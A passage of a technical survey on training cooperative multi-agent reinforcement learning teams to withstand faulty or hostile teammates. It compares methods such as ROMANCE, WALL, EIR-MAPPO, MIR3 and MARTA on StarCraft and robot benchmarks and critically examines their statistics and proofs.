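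Their method beat the best of the others by 5.43 points on average, a statistically significant difference. In photographs of the final positions, the loyal robots had gathered as usual under the other attacks, while the adversary had driven away. Under their attack, one loyal robot joined the adversary instead of the group. Eight of the nine loyal robots still gathered, so the physical result is much milder than the StarCraft results. But it shows that an adversary's influence on its teammates can carry over from simulation to hardware.

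The experiments compare one hostile policy with another, so they can't be used to measure how much of the damage is due to intent. Measuring that would require tests in which one of the ten robots drives at random or stands still. Li and colleagues' 2025 study tested both random and worst-case actions, but it mainly analyzes correlations rather than the loss from each.

### Whether worst-case teammates are realistic

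The obvious objection to all these tests is that broken hardware has no goals. A learned adversary trains against a fixed team until it finds the team's weaknesses, then adjusts its actions to the situation, while a seized motor does neither. Engineers who design for the worst case may give up everyday performance to guard against behaviour that no fault would produce.

Sun and Wang's theory shows one way a worst case can overstate the harm from a faulty teammate. Their main adversary is an insider that observes the team's planned actions before replacing its own. They also analyse a blind adversary, which must act without observing the current plan. A hardware fault cannot respond to the plan either, so the damage a blind adversary can do is an upper limit on the harm from a fault. The insider can do at least as much damage as the blind adversary, so it may overstate that harm further.

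Deliberate attacks also need access that an enemy may not have. Li, Guo and colleagues call attacks on observations impractical because the attacker must alter an agent's inputs and have access to its network. Their adversary avoids both requirements, but it still has to train in a simulator with the policies of its future teammates.

Yet some ordinary faults resemble the adversaries in these experiments. The hostile Stalker mostly left the battle and hid, and a drone that loses its radio link and flies home affects its team in much the same way. Some sensor faults also produce consistent errors rather than random noise. A stuck altimeter is wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors do not average out and may happen to push the policy towards a harmful action. Such faults may be rare, but they have many chances to occur in a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that one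 fault in 1,000 is nearly as harmful as the worst case. A team of eight with a 10% crash rate per drone averages 0.8 faults per mission, so it would meet such a fault about once in 1,250 missions, or once every 25 days at 50 missions a day.

The objection is weakest in war, because an enemy chooses its targets. It can shoot down the drone whose loss hurts the team most, without taking control of any teammate. The damage is then the maximum over the team's members rather than the average expected from random removal. The difference could be large in a StarCraft team with a single healer. The attack experiments here take control of agents or mislead them, so they do not measure targeted removal, which is probably the more common threat to a drone team.

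How much the dispute matters depends on the type of fault. On 2s3z, the team won 3.4% of battles when the Stalker acted randomly and 0% when it was hostile, so a designer needs the same improvement whichever fault they expect. For sensor errors on 3s5z, QMIX won 94% of battles under random noise and 32% under aimed errors, so the choice of test determines whether the team looks reliable or unusable.

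Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adversarial tests miss situations in which healthy agents fail to cooperate without any interference. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates of how much of it they can still earn, so the researchers look for starting positions where the agents' highest Q-values differ widely, for example 100 for one agent and 20 for another. In most of their tests across four environments, running the team from those positions exposed more failures than random or genetic search did.

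## Training alongside adversarial teammates

One way to prepare a team for a hostile member is to give it one during training. Most methods of this kind repeat the same loop:

1. Choose which agents will be hostile, often just one, and let an adversary's policy control them.
2. Hold the other agents' policies fixed and train the adversary to lower the team's reward.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and train the other agents to raise the reward.
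4. Repeat, so that each side keeps adapting to the other.

As with random crashes, ordinary algorithms such as QMIX and MAPPO are enough to train the team or its adversary, because whichever one stays fixed acts as part of the other's environment. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a team facing a fixed adversary.

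To write down what the loop aims for, let θ = (θ₁, …, θₙ), where θᵢ is 1 if the adversary controls agent i and 0 if it does not. The loop searches for

max_π E_θ [ min_π̂ J(π, π̂, θ) ],

where π is the team's joint policy, π̂ is the adversary's policy, J is the expected total reward, and E_θ averages over the possible choices of hostile agents. When researchers train a traitor against a finished team, they calculate only the inner minimum. Adversarial training also changes π, to make that minimum as high as possible.

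### Why one adversary is not enough

A team that trains against a single adversary tends to learn a response to that adversary's current behavior. In a hypothetical example, the adversary can either hide or lure its teammates away, and the team has three possible responses.

| Team's response | Win rate if the adversary hides | Win rate if it lures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 90% |
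| C | 75% | 75% |

While the adversary hides, the team learns response A in step 3, because A scores 90% and C only 75%. The adversary then learns to lure in step 2, the team learns response B in step 3, and the cycle repeats. The team never learns C, the only response that protects it from both tactics. If the team instead met both kinds of adversary equally often, it would learn C, because C would average 75% and A and B would each average 60%.

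Comparing two older methods, RARL and RAP, is one way to test this reasoning. RARL, designed for single agents, trains against one adversary. RAP extends it to a population of adversaries and draws one at random for each episode. Yuan and colleagues applied both to QMIX on six SMAC maps and tested the teams against attackers from separate training runs. On average across the maps, teams trained with plain QMIX won 32% of battles, those trained with RARL won 58% and those trained with RAP won 70%.

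Even with a population of adversarial teammates, if every member adapts to the current team, older tactics disappear from training and the team can lose the ability to respond to them.

### Fixed and varying shares of adversaries

Phan and colleagues applied adversarial training to cooperative teams in two early methods, ARTS (2020) and RADAR (2021). In ARTS, a fixed share of the agents are antagonists, trained to lower the reward, and the rest are protagonists, trained to raise it. RADAR varies the share of antagonists and trains each side by splitting its value among its members, much as VDN and QMIX do for a single team.

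A team of four that always trains with one hostile member never practises with none or with two. Varying the share of hostile members removes that gap, but the protagonists still have no indication of which teammates are hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* that both methods therefore produce behaviour that works on average across the possibilities but may suit none of them well.

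Other methods avoid choosing a share by treating every teammate as slightly hostile. M3DDPG, a variant of MADDPG, trains each agent as if all the others' actions shifted a little in the direction worst for that agent. It needs no separate adversary, but it prepares agents for all their teammates working against them at once, which almost never happens.

### ROMANCE

Yuan and colleagues' method, ROMANCE, trains a team against a changing population of attackers. An attacker can seize any agent for one step at a time, up to K times per battle. It learns only which agent to seize and when, because the forced action is always the one with the lowest value under that agent's individual value function, Qᵢ.

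An attacker that uses its K attacks in the opening seconds has none left for the decisive moment. ROMANCE discourages this by training each attacker to maximise

E [ Σₜ γᵗ (−rₜ − η D(vₜ ‖ p_ref)) ].

Here rₜ is the team's reward, vₜ gives the attacker's probabilities of seizing each agent or none, and p_ref is a reference rule that seldom attacks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far vₜ departs from p_ref, and η sets the size of the penalty. The attacker strikes only when the expected damage outweighs the penalty. A further term rewards the population for how differently its members choose victims in the same situations.

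ROMANCE also keeps an archive of past attackers. In each round, it picks several of the most damaging ones, trains them further against the current team, and trains the team against them. It adds a new attacker to the archive if its behaviour differs enough from that of the most similar attacker already there. Otherwise, it keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, ROMANCE removes the oldest attacker.

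The table shows Yuan and colleagues' win rates, in per cent, averaged over the six maps. "Random actions" is QMIX trained with random attacks. The last column uses attackers that none of the teams had faced before, taken from extra runs of ROMANCE.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | New ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| Random actions | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| RARL | 87 | 69 | 58 |
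| RAP | 94 | 80 | 70 |
| ROMANCE | 96 | 83 | 83 |

ROMANCE scored 51 points higher than plain QMIX against the new attackers. Without attacks, it did no worse on average, though it was significantly worse on one of the six maps and significantly better on another. The test favours ROMANCE over its rivals because the attackers in the last column came from the same procedure as the ones it trained with.

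The attacks are also far milder than a teammate that is hostile for the whole battle. On 2s3z, training allowed at most K = 8 forced actions per battle, about 3% of the 250 that five units can choose in 50 steps. When Yuan and colleagues raised the limit to 14 for testing only, ROMANCE's win rate fell from 82% to 42% and plain QMIX's from 27% to 3%. The training still helped, but a team whose win rate roughly halves when the attacks nearly double would probably not withstand such a teammate.

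Illustrated battles on the map MMM suggest that the ROMANCE team learned to adapt when a teammate was disrupted. When an attack drew one Marauder away, the rest of the plain QMIX team continued its assault, while the ROMANCE team retreated and waited for the Marauder to rejoin. When attacks kept the Medivac from healing, healthy ROMANCE units moved forward to cover the dying ones.

The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes ROMANCE as an early example of evolving attackers and defenders together. It reports that later researchers have applied this principle to the safety of large general-purpose AI models, for instance by evolving harmful prompts while training agents to resist them.

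### Wolfpack attacks and the WALL defence

Attacking one agent at a time leaves its teammates free to help it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that also targets those helpers. The attack first forces one randomly chosen agent to take the action with the lowest team Q-value. It then estimates how each teammate's Q-values would shift to compensate, and for the next three steps it targets the agents whose values would shift most. It uses a network that predicts 20 steps ahead to find the moments when this sequence would do the most harm.

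Their defence, WALL, is QMIX trained under this attack. They compared it with earlier methods on the same six maps Yuan and colleagues used, with five training runs each. One of these methods, ERNIE, penalises a policy whose output changes a lot when its input changes a little. The table gives average win rates in per cent.

| Training | No attack | Random attack | ROMANCE attackers | Wolfpack attack |
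|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QMIX | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ERNIE | 99.1 | 82.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The team trained with ROMANCE won 87.5% of battles against ROMANCE's own kind of attacker and 59.1% against the Wolfpack attack, which was not used in its training. The team trained only with random actions did four points better against Wolfpack, but that gap is small compared with the differences between training runs, so the two are best treated as equal. Training against varied, evolved attackers therefore brought no visible advantage against a different kind of attack.

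WALL trained with neither random attacks nor ROMANCE attackers, but it won more battles against each than the methods that had trained with them. In an illustrated battle on 2s3z, the agents that were not under attack moved to protect the ones that were.

The Wolfpack attack is strong partly because it forces many actions. On 8m, one attack controls one Marine for one step and then three Marines for three steps, forcing ten actions in total, while an attacker limited to one agent per step forces four in the same time. The choice of helpers and timing also matters. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues kept the number of attacks the same but chose the helpers and the timing at random, the attack did less damage and the team that trained against it was less robust.

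The other variations support the case against a single fixed adversary and show that training against a harsher adversary doesn't always make a team more robust. A team became more robust when the first victim was chosen at random than when it was always the most damaging choice. Training with attacks only at a few critical moments also produced weaker teams.

Win rates from different papers are not comparable even when the attack has the same name. Plain QMIX won 32% of its battles against ROMANCE attackers in Yuan and colleagues' tests but 70% in these, so the attackers here were probably much weaker.

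### EIR-MAPPO: acting on a belief about each teammate

ROMANCE and Wolfpack attackers seize an agent for at most a few steps at a time. Li, Guo and colleagues instead study an adversary that controls the same agent for the whole episode. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, lets each agent adjust to its teammates according to how likely each one is to be hostile. Its objective is

max_π E_{θ ~ p(θ | H)} [ min_π̂ V_θ(s) ].

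The symbols are as follows:

- θ lists each agent's type, 1 for hostile and 0 for cooperative. Nature draws it at the start of the episode and it does not change.
- H is the history of observations and actions so far.
- p(θ | H) is the belief, the probability of each possible θ given that history. Each agent i forms its own belief bᵢ from its own history.
- π(a | H, b) is the cooperative policy, which takes in the belief as well as the history.
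- π̂(a | H, θ) is the adversary's policy. The adversary has access to the true types.
- V_θ(s) is the expected discounted team reward from state s when the types are θ and the two sides follow π and π̂.

This objective differs from the loop's ordinary one only in using the updated odds p(θ | H) instead of the fixed odds p(θ). Game theorists call a decision based on fixed odds *ex ante* and one based on updated odds *ex interim*, which "EI" stands for.

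An agent can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a teammate is hostile. Suppose it starts with a 10% belief that the teammate is hostile, and that a hostile agent would walk away from the enemy 80% of the time and a loyal one 10%. If the teammate walks away, the odds change from 1:9 to 8:9, so the belief rises to 47%. If the teammate does it again, the odds become 64:9 and the belief 88%. It then no longer makes sense for the agent to count on the teammate, as it did at 10%.

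Bayes' rule requires the other agents' policies, which are not available during a mission. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a network to estimate the belief about their types from the agent's own history, using the true types from the simulator as labels. The method updates the adversary faster than the team, so the team always trains against an adversary close to the worst case for its current policy.

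Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* one against the worst adversary. The proof relies on the belief converging to the true types. A StarCraft battle may end before the belief converges, and a clever adversary could behave well until the decisive moment, so experiments are needed to measure the benefit.

The tests covered a small matrix game, Level-Based Foraging with four agents, and the StarCraft map 4m_vs_3m, where four Marines face three. Without an adversary, the method earned about as much reward as plain MAPPO. When a newly trained worst-case adversary controlled one agent, the method came close to the maximum reward on all three tasks (20 in StarCraft) and matched an ideal version that received the true types. A version without the belief, modelled partly on ARTS, did worse.

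One battle shows how the belief could matter. In the team without beliefs, two half-healthy Marines retreated when the hostile Marine advanced, as if it were coming to relieve them. This exposed a badly damaged teammate, which died at once. The team with beliefs kept concentrating its fire and rotated its damaged Marines out of danger.

The researchers also tested EIR-MAPPO on faults it had not trained for, including random actions by one agent, misleading sensor readings, and adversaries that had learned to attack a different algorithm. Averaged over all the attacks, its reward was about 6% higher than the other methods' on both the matrix game and foraging, and 25% higher in StarCraft. The StarCraft task is forgiving, though, because with one Marine hostile, the three loyal ones still face only three enemies.

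### MIR3: robustness without an adversary

The number of possible combinations of hostile teammates grows quickly with team size. In a team of ten robots, there are 10 ways for exactly one to be hostile, 45 ways for exactly two, and 1,023 ways for at least one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* that no training run can explore so many cases properly, and that the adversaries therefore stay weak and the team learns to resist only weak ones. Their criticism also covers EIR-MAPPO, which several of them had worked on.

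Their alternative, MIR3, trains the team in ordinary episodes with no adversary at all. It maximises

Σₜ E [ rₜ − λ I(hₜ; aₜ) ],

where

- rₜ is the team's reward at step t, and E averages over episodes without an adversary;
- hₜ is the set of all the agents' histories up to step t, and aₜ is their joint action;
- I(hₜ; aₜ) is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much the histories reveal about the actions;
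- λ, which cannot be negative, sets how heavily the method penalises that dependence.

Mutual information measures how much knowing an agent's history reduces uncertainty about its action, I(h; a) = H(a) − H(a | h). Suppose an agent meets two situations equally often. If it always attacks in one and always retreats in the other, its history determines its action and I is 1 bit. If it attacks 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, I is only about 0.05 bits. In the second case, a teammate that misleads the agent about the situation can change the agent's behaviour only slightly.

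The penalty thus targets the damage a traitor does by misleading its teammates, and can do little about the loss of the traitor's own contribution. It also applies to all information in the history, including the enemy's position, so it may suppress useful reactions along with harmful ones. On 4m_vs_3m with MADDPG, values of λ up to 0.0005 improved robustness and slightly improved ordinary play. Above that, performance collapsed both with and without an adversary.

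Li, Xu and colleagues derive MIR3's objective as a lower bound on a measure that combines performance with and without attacks. They assume that attacks make all histories equally likely, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. The derivation also drops the reward earned under attack, which is valid only if that reward is never negative. The resulting bound has no term for the reward the team keeps when attacked, so the main evidence for MIR3 is experimental.

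MIR3 was tested on six StarCraft tasks and on simulated quadrotors. A single hostile agent made the standard StarCraft maps unwinnable, so the team was given extra agents. After each team finished training, a new worst-case adversary was trained against it. On all six StarCraft tasks, MIR3 performed better under attack than M3DDPG, ERNIE and two other methods, without losing performance when there was no attack. On the quadrotor tasks, where the comparison also included EIR-MAPPO, MIR3 again did best under attack by one or two adversaries.

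A team trained with MIR3 meets no adversaries in training, so the comparison does not favour MIR3 in the way that Yuan and colleagues' test favoured ROMANCE. Teams trained with the other methods did well against the adversaries they had trained with but failed against new ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), says that MIR3 may do worse than adversarial training when a task has only one or a few possible threats, because training can then cover them all.

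MIR3's results depend on the underlying algorithm. With QMIX, loyal Marines often wandered without shooting under the other methods, and did so less often under MIR3. Both versions of the paper point to QMIX's assumption that a rise in any agent's value is good for the team, which is false when an agent is hostile. In the larger task 9m_vs_8m, even the MIR3 agents sometimes failed to attack the same enemy.

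MIR3 also trains faster than the methods that model an adversary. On 4m_vs_3m with MADDPG, a unit of training took 0.31 seconds with MIR3, compared with 0.28 for plain MADDPG and 0.40 to 0.48 for the methods that model an adversary. On 9m_vs_8m, MIR3 took 55% longer than plain MADDPG, and the other methods took longer still.

### Ten robots in an arena

Li, Xu and colleagues also tested MIR3 on physical robots. As in the earlier test of adversarial influence, ten e-puck2 robots, one of them hostile, had to gather using policies trained in simulation. Over ten runs per method, MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than the next best method's. Several robots running plain MADDPG failed to gather. Under the other baselines, including EIR-MAPPO, the adversary misled one or more loyal robots.

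In the simulated runs, one source of the problem was that ordinary training had taught the robots to form a tight group and then wait for the rest. The adversary never came, so the MADDPG robots kept waiting. Robots trained with M3DDPG or ERNIE moved towards it as a group, but slowly. Robots trained with MIR3 chased it, although they had never trained with an adversary that ran away. In the physical runs, where collisions, friction and inaccurate sensors changed how the robots moved, the loyal robots gathered without chasing the adversary.

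This is useful evidence that the training carries over to hardware, but the gathering task has no enemy and no time-critical division of labour. ROMANCE and WALL have been tested only in StarCraft. It is also unclear how they compare with EIR-MAPPO and MIR3, because the experiments hardly overlap. ERNIE is the only competing method that both Lee, Hwang and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues tested, and it did poorly in both studies.

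### Does such training make teams over-cautious?

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that agents trained to treat every teammate as an adversary will stop relying on one another even when no teammate is adversarial, and may not cooperate at all. Their StarCraft experiments provide some support. When a teammate was adversarial, agents trained this way seldom followed it, but they also stopped concentrating their fire and lost.

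Training with an adversary does not always lower a team's win rate in games without attacks. RARL lowered it by about 8 points in Yuan and colleagues' tests and 6 in Lee, Hwang and colleagues'. RAP lowered it by 2 and 4 points. ROMANCE raised it by 1 point in the first tests and lowered it by 2 in the second, and WALL raised it slightly.

RARL's poor results seem more likely to come from training that usually works but occasionally fails than from its focus on the worst case, which is the explanation Yuan and colleagues give. On the map 1c3s5z, RARL's five runs averaged 84.0% without attacks, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points. Four runs near 99% and one near 24% would give almost exactly those figures. The results on MMM (an average of 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 20.8 points) fit four runs near 100% and one near 53%.

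The objection shouldn't be dismissed on win rates alone. Plain QMIX already wins 98.7% of battles on these maps, so a team could fight more slowly, lose more units and still win nearly as often. Mission time or the number of surviving units would reveal such caution. SMACv2 leaves more room for the win rate to rise or fall. There, IBAL, a method from Lee, Kang and colleagues, raised the fault-free win rate for all three armies, by 6 to 23 points. That counts against a general rule that robustness reduces performance, although IBAL's disturbances differ from those a traitor causes.

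The researchers had also tuned their methods to avoid the problem. Yuan and colleagues capped the number of attacks because an unlimited attacker could destroy the team. WALL's training on 8m deteriorated when four helpers were under attack instead of three. In the MIR3 experiments, M3DDPG could not learn to cooperate at all when its imagined perturbations were large, so the researchers used the largest that still allowed it. The small performance losses in the tables therefore apply to adversaries whose strength was carefully chosen. A designer who needs protection from a stronger adversary may have to accept a larger loss. MARTA addresses part of this tuning problem by learning when a fault should occur during training.

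Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often the team will be attacked. If the training loses c points in missions without an attack and gains g points in missions with one, it is worthwhile when the share of attacked missions is greater than c / (c + g). In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' results for the Wolfpack attack, ROMANCE loses 1.7 points and gains 19.7, so it is worthwhile if more than 8% of missions suffer such an attack. RARL loses 6.2 and gains 13.1, so the threshold is 32%. Against random attacks, RARL's team won slightly fewer battles than plain QMIX (78.0% versus 78.6%), so RARL would not be worthwhile however often such faults occurred.

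## Learning when and which agent should fail in training

An adversary that attacks at every step can stop a team from learning, while faults at random moments often do no harm and teach the team little. The coach adjusts how often StarCraft units crash, but which units crash is random. MARTA (Multi-Agent Robust Training Algorithm), which Mguni and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, learns when a fault would hurt the team most and which agent it should affect. ROMANCE's attackers also learn this, but MARTA attaches an explicit penalty to each fault. It also comes with convergence proofs for simplified cases.

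### The Switcher and the Adversary

MARTA adds two learners to the simulator, the Switcher and the Adversary. At each step of training:

1. Each agent i proposes an action aᵢ from its policy, and the Adversary proposes a faulty action fᵢ for it.
2. The Switcher picks a number g from 0 to n, where 0 means no fault and i means that agent i fails.
3. If g = i, the simulator carries out fᵢ instead of aᵢ. The other agents' actions stand.
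4. The team learns to raise its reward, and the Adversary, unless it acts at random, learns to lower it.

The Switcher maximises

v_S(s) = −E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + c · 1(gₜ ≠ 0) ) ],

where aₜ is the joint action after any override, and 1(gₜ ≠ 0) is 1 on a step with a fault and 0 otherwise. The Switcher therefore gains whatever the team loses, but pays the activation cost c for each step of fault. As c approaches zero, it has no reason to hold back and can strike in every state, as in ordinary adversarial training. Mguni and colleagues expect that to produce over-cautious teams. If c is very large, the Switcher never strikes and the team trains without faults.

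The Adversary's faulty actions are either uniformly random or worst-case. In the worst-case tests, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−Q), where Q is its learned value, so worse actions are more likely. The strength of this bias depends on the size of the rewards. If two actions have values of 400 and 390, the worse one is about 22,000 times as likely. In Level-Based Foraging, a successful team earns a total of about 1. If the Q-values stay on that scale, no action can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so a "worst-case" agent there behaves much like a random one.

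Mguni and colleagues point out that the Switcher and the Adversary have no role after training, so the team runs as fast as before. This also means the agents get no help noticing a real failure.

### A junction and an empty road

Let Q(s, a) be the team's Q-value for joint action a in state s. The Switcher strikes if

max_a Q(s, a) − min_{i, aᵢ} max_{a₋ᵢ} Q(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) > c.

The first term is the team's value when every agent works. The second is its value when the most damaging agent takes its most damaging action and the others respond as well as they can. The difference is the damage from the worst available fault.

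In this invented example from Traffic Junction, the team's value without a fault is −2 and c is 3.

| Fault | Team's value after the fault | Damage | Switcher's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car enters a busy junction out of turn | −12 | 10 | 7 |
| Next car in the queue brakes | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Car on an empty road brakes | −3 | 1 | −2 |

The Switcher strikes only the car at the junction. With c close to zero, it would also strike on the empty road, and with c = 12 it would never strike. If the other cars learn to slow down before the junction, a strike there does less damage. Once that damage falls below 3, the Switcher stops striking there, and training shifts to the remaining weak spots.

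The right value of c depends on the task because c is in the same units as the reward. Setting c = 3 works in this example, but it would rule out faults altogether in foraging, where a fault can lower the team's reward by at most about 1 point.

In Mguni and colleagues' Traffic Junction tests, the Switcher struck mostly at the junctions and where cars enter or leave the map. That fits the example, but every route passes through those places, so a Switcher that struck at random would produce a similar pattern unless the counts are adjusted for the traffic in each cell.

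### A fixed budget of failures

MARTA-B, a variant for cases where a sensible c is hard to choose, limits the number of failures. It adds the remaining budget y to the state, so the Switcher acts on (s, y) and can learn when to save a failure for later. Suppose it has one failure left and a car is on the empty road, five steps from the busy junction. A failure now would lose the team 1 point, while a failure at the junction would lose it 0.99⁵ × 10 ≈ 9.5 points at a discount factor of 0.99, so the Switcher waits.

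Mguni and colleagues write the constraint as a single budget for all training episodes, whereas ROMANCE's limit applies to each battle. If the Switcher used up its budget early, the team would finish training without faults and might forget how to handle them, which a separate budget for each episode would avoid.

### What the theory proves

Let v(s | π, g) be the team's expected discounted reward when the team follows the joint policy π, the Switcher follows the policy g, and the Adversary always makes its best reply. The main theorem is that the game has a unique minimax value,

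v*(s) = min_g max_π v(s | π, g) = max_π min_g v(s | π, g).

The equality means that neither side gains by committing to its policy second. The proof uses an operator that updates the estimated value of every state by looking one step ahead. Applying it to two different estimates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeated updates lead every starting estimate to the same final one. At γ = 0.99, the gap halves in 69 updates or fewer. One of the three inequalities in the published proof is generally false when the two estimates are equal, but the other two are enough to prove this bound.

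Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the solution when it stores values in a table. On the StarCraft map 8m, this table could need over 7 billion entries for a single state, because eight Marines with up to 13 actions each have about 816 million joint actions and the Switcher has nine choices.

A second result covers the case where a linear approximation, a weighted sum of fixed features, replaces the table. The method still converges, and its error is at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of the best possible fit with those features. That factor is about 7 at γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is useful only if the features can fit the true values closely. The researchers also prove convergence for MARTA-B.

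The MARTA paper states that its theoretical guarantees do not extend directly to deep neural networks, which its experiments use. The theory therefore shows that MARTA has a well-defined goal, but does not guarantee that a trained team reaches it.

Two of the assumptions also limit what the theory covers. The first is that the Switcher intervenes only a finite number of times. This rules out striking at every step of an endless task, but any real episode satisfies the assumption. The second is that the system is ergodic, meaning its long-run statistics do not depend on where it starts. Permanent destruction breaks this assumption within a mission, because a team that has lost a drone can never return to full strength.

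### Agents with partial views

Each agent in MARTA's model receives only its own observation, but the proof uses the full state. In the proof's one-step update, the Adversary chooses the faulty agent and its action, and the survivors then choose their best joint reply given the full state. This describes a central controller that observes everything, including the failure, whereas a car in Traffic Junction can't react to a breakdown outside its short view. The agents also have no memory, so they can't learn from a teammate's past behaviour that it is faulty.

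The order of moves matters even when everyone sees the whole road. In an example with three cars and two lanes, the team earns 1 point if cars 1 and 2 choose the same lane and car 3 chooses the other. Car 3 fails, and the Adversary chooses its lane.

- If cars 1 and 2 choose after car 3 has moved, they always earn the point.
- If all three move at once but cars 1 and 2 can follow a shared coin toss, they earn 1/2 on average.
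- If cars 1 and 2 choose independently, the most they can guarantee is 1/4, by each tossing its own coin.

The two sides of the theorem's equation also differ when the cars choose independently. If the Adversary must fix its probabilities first, cars 1 and 2 can earn at least 1/2 by both taking the lane that car 3 is less likely to choose. If cars 1 and 2 must fix theirs first, they can guarantee only 1/4. The equality therefore can't hold in general for a decentralised team, whose agents act independently and at the same time. For such a team, v* is better read as an upper limit.

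Game theorists usually study this kind of conflict as an adversarial team Markov game, in which a team with a common reward faces one opponent that gains whatever the team loses. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) classes it as a general-sum game despite the opposed rewards, because the team consists of separate players. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) treats finding an equilibrium as a nonconvex problem, in which small policy improvements may lead to a suboptimal solution. The opponent in these games is an extra player and does not take over a team member, but MARTA faces the same difficulty because its team also consists of separate players.

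### Gains in four environments

Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA in Traffic Junction, Level-Based Foraging, StarCraft and SimpleTag, a predator-prey task from the particle environments. The baselines were the same algorithms trained with faults but without a Switcher. The fault probability in the table is the chance at each step that one agent takes a faulty action. The scores are average rewards over three training runs, with standard deviations.

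| Task | Algorithm and team size | Fault probability | Faulty agent | Baseline | With MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX, 6 | 0.1 | fixed | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 | 11.1% |
| Traffic Junction | VDN, 4 | 0.1 | changes | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 | 37.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX, 4 | 0.2 | changes | 0.65 ± 0.279 | 0.94 ± 0.043 | 44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN, 4 | 0.4 | changes | 0.94 ± 0.002 | 0.97 ± 0.021 | 3.2% |
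| SimpleTag | QMIX, 4 | 0.1 | fixed | 395.3 ± 14.8 | 479.8 ± 26.2 | 21.4% |
| SimpleTag | MADDPG, 4 | 0.4 | changes | 267.3 ± 9.4 | 297.5 ± 6.5 | 11.2% |

The largest gain in the table, 44.6% in foraging, is among the least certain. The baseline's standard deviation is so large that one failed run could explain most of the gap. For example, two runs near 0.85 and one near 0.25 would give roughly the published figures. MARTA also raised QMIX only to the score that VDN reached without MARTA when faults were twice as likely.

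In a t-test calculated from the averages and standard deviations, three of the six gains are significant at the 5% level: VDN in Traffic Junction and both algorithms in SimpleTag. The other three could be due to chance.

Percentage gains mean little in Traffic Junction, where the rewards are penalties and the best scores are closest to zero. Adding 60 points to both VDN scores would double the gain from 38% to 76% without changing the difference between them. The six-car QMIX team's total score over training was 42% worse with MARTA, although its final score was better. Mguni and colleagues' claim that MARTA consistently learns faster is therefore wrong for that team.

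On the original SMAC maps, the gains varied much more. With QMIX, MARTA raised the reward over the faulty-agent baseline by 114.9% on 3m but only 9.3% on 8m. With VDN, the gain on 3m was 116.7%.

SMAC's maximum reward is usually 20, so a baseline that more than doubled on 3m can have scored no more than about 9, which is very poor. A rise from 5 to 10.7 would also be a 114.9% gain, but the team might still lose nearly every battle. In Guo and colleagues' tests on another map, a QMIX team earned 10.1 without winning any. On 8m, the baseline could have been as high as 18.3, which would have left little room for improvement. The large difference between the two maps may therefore reflect the baselines more than how well MARTA works on each.

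### Whether choosing the fault helps

It is unclear how much of these gains comes from the Switcher, because harsher or more frequent faults in training could account for some of them. In the six comparisons in the table, the baselines trained with random faulty actions, while MARTA trained with worst-case ones. MARTA's teams may also have faced more faults. The version of the paper that covers only these three tasks gives c = 0 as the default, which means the Switcher receives no penalty for causing a fault.

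With c = 0, the Switcher also has no reason to save its strikes for critical moments, although it can still choose the agent whose failure does the most damage. When Mguni and colleagues raised c in Traffic Junction, the Switcher struck less often, as intended. They note that a high cost may reduce robustness. The main argument for a positive c is that the team should then play less cautiously when no agent is faulty, so a fair test of c has to include episodes without faults.

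Comparing MARTA with a version that has a random trigger is a better test of the Switcher's choices. Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with such a version and with EIR-MAPPO, in which agents act on a belief about which teammates are hostile. MARTA performed about as well as both when the same agent was always faulty, and better when the faulty agent changed.

When the same agent is always the faulty one, the Switcher can choose only when it fails. The lack of a clear advantage in this setting suggests that choosing which agent fails matters more than choosing when. This agrees with the attack experiments on mixed StarCraft armies, where attacking the right agent made a large difference.

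The comparison with EIR-MAPPO is less informative, because Li and colleagues designed that method for a teammate that stays hostile for the whole episode. When the fault moves from agent to agent, a belief based on past behaviour soon goes out of date. MARTA's advantage in that setting does not show that it would cope better with a permanently hostile teammate.

Except for MARTA's random faults, both methods also train against an adversary that tries to minimize the team's reward. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) extends the belief approach to adversaries whose aim the team does not know, such as an agent pursuing some other goal in a way that harms the team.

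### Short faults in small teams

Three training runs per condition are too few to measure gains of this size precisely. Mguni and colleagues' evaluation procedure reports the best checkpoint, the saved copy of the policies with the highest average reward, which favours methods whose performance varies widely during training. The scores in the table are less affected because they average the last five checkpoints of each run.

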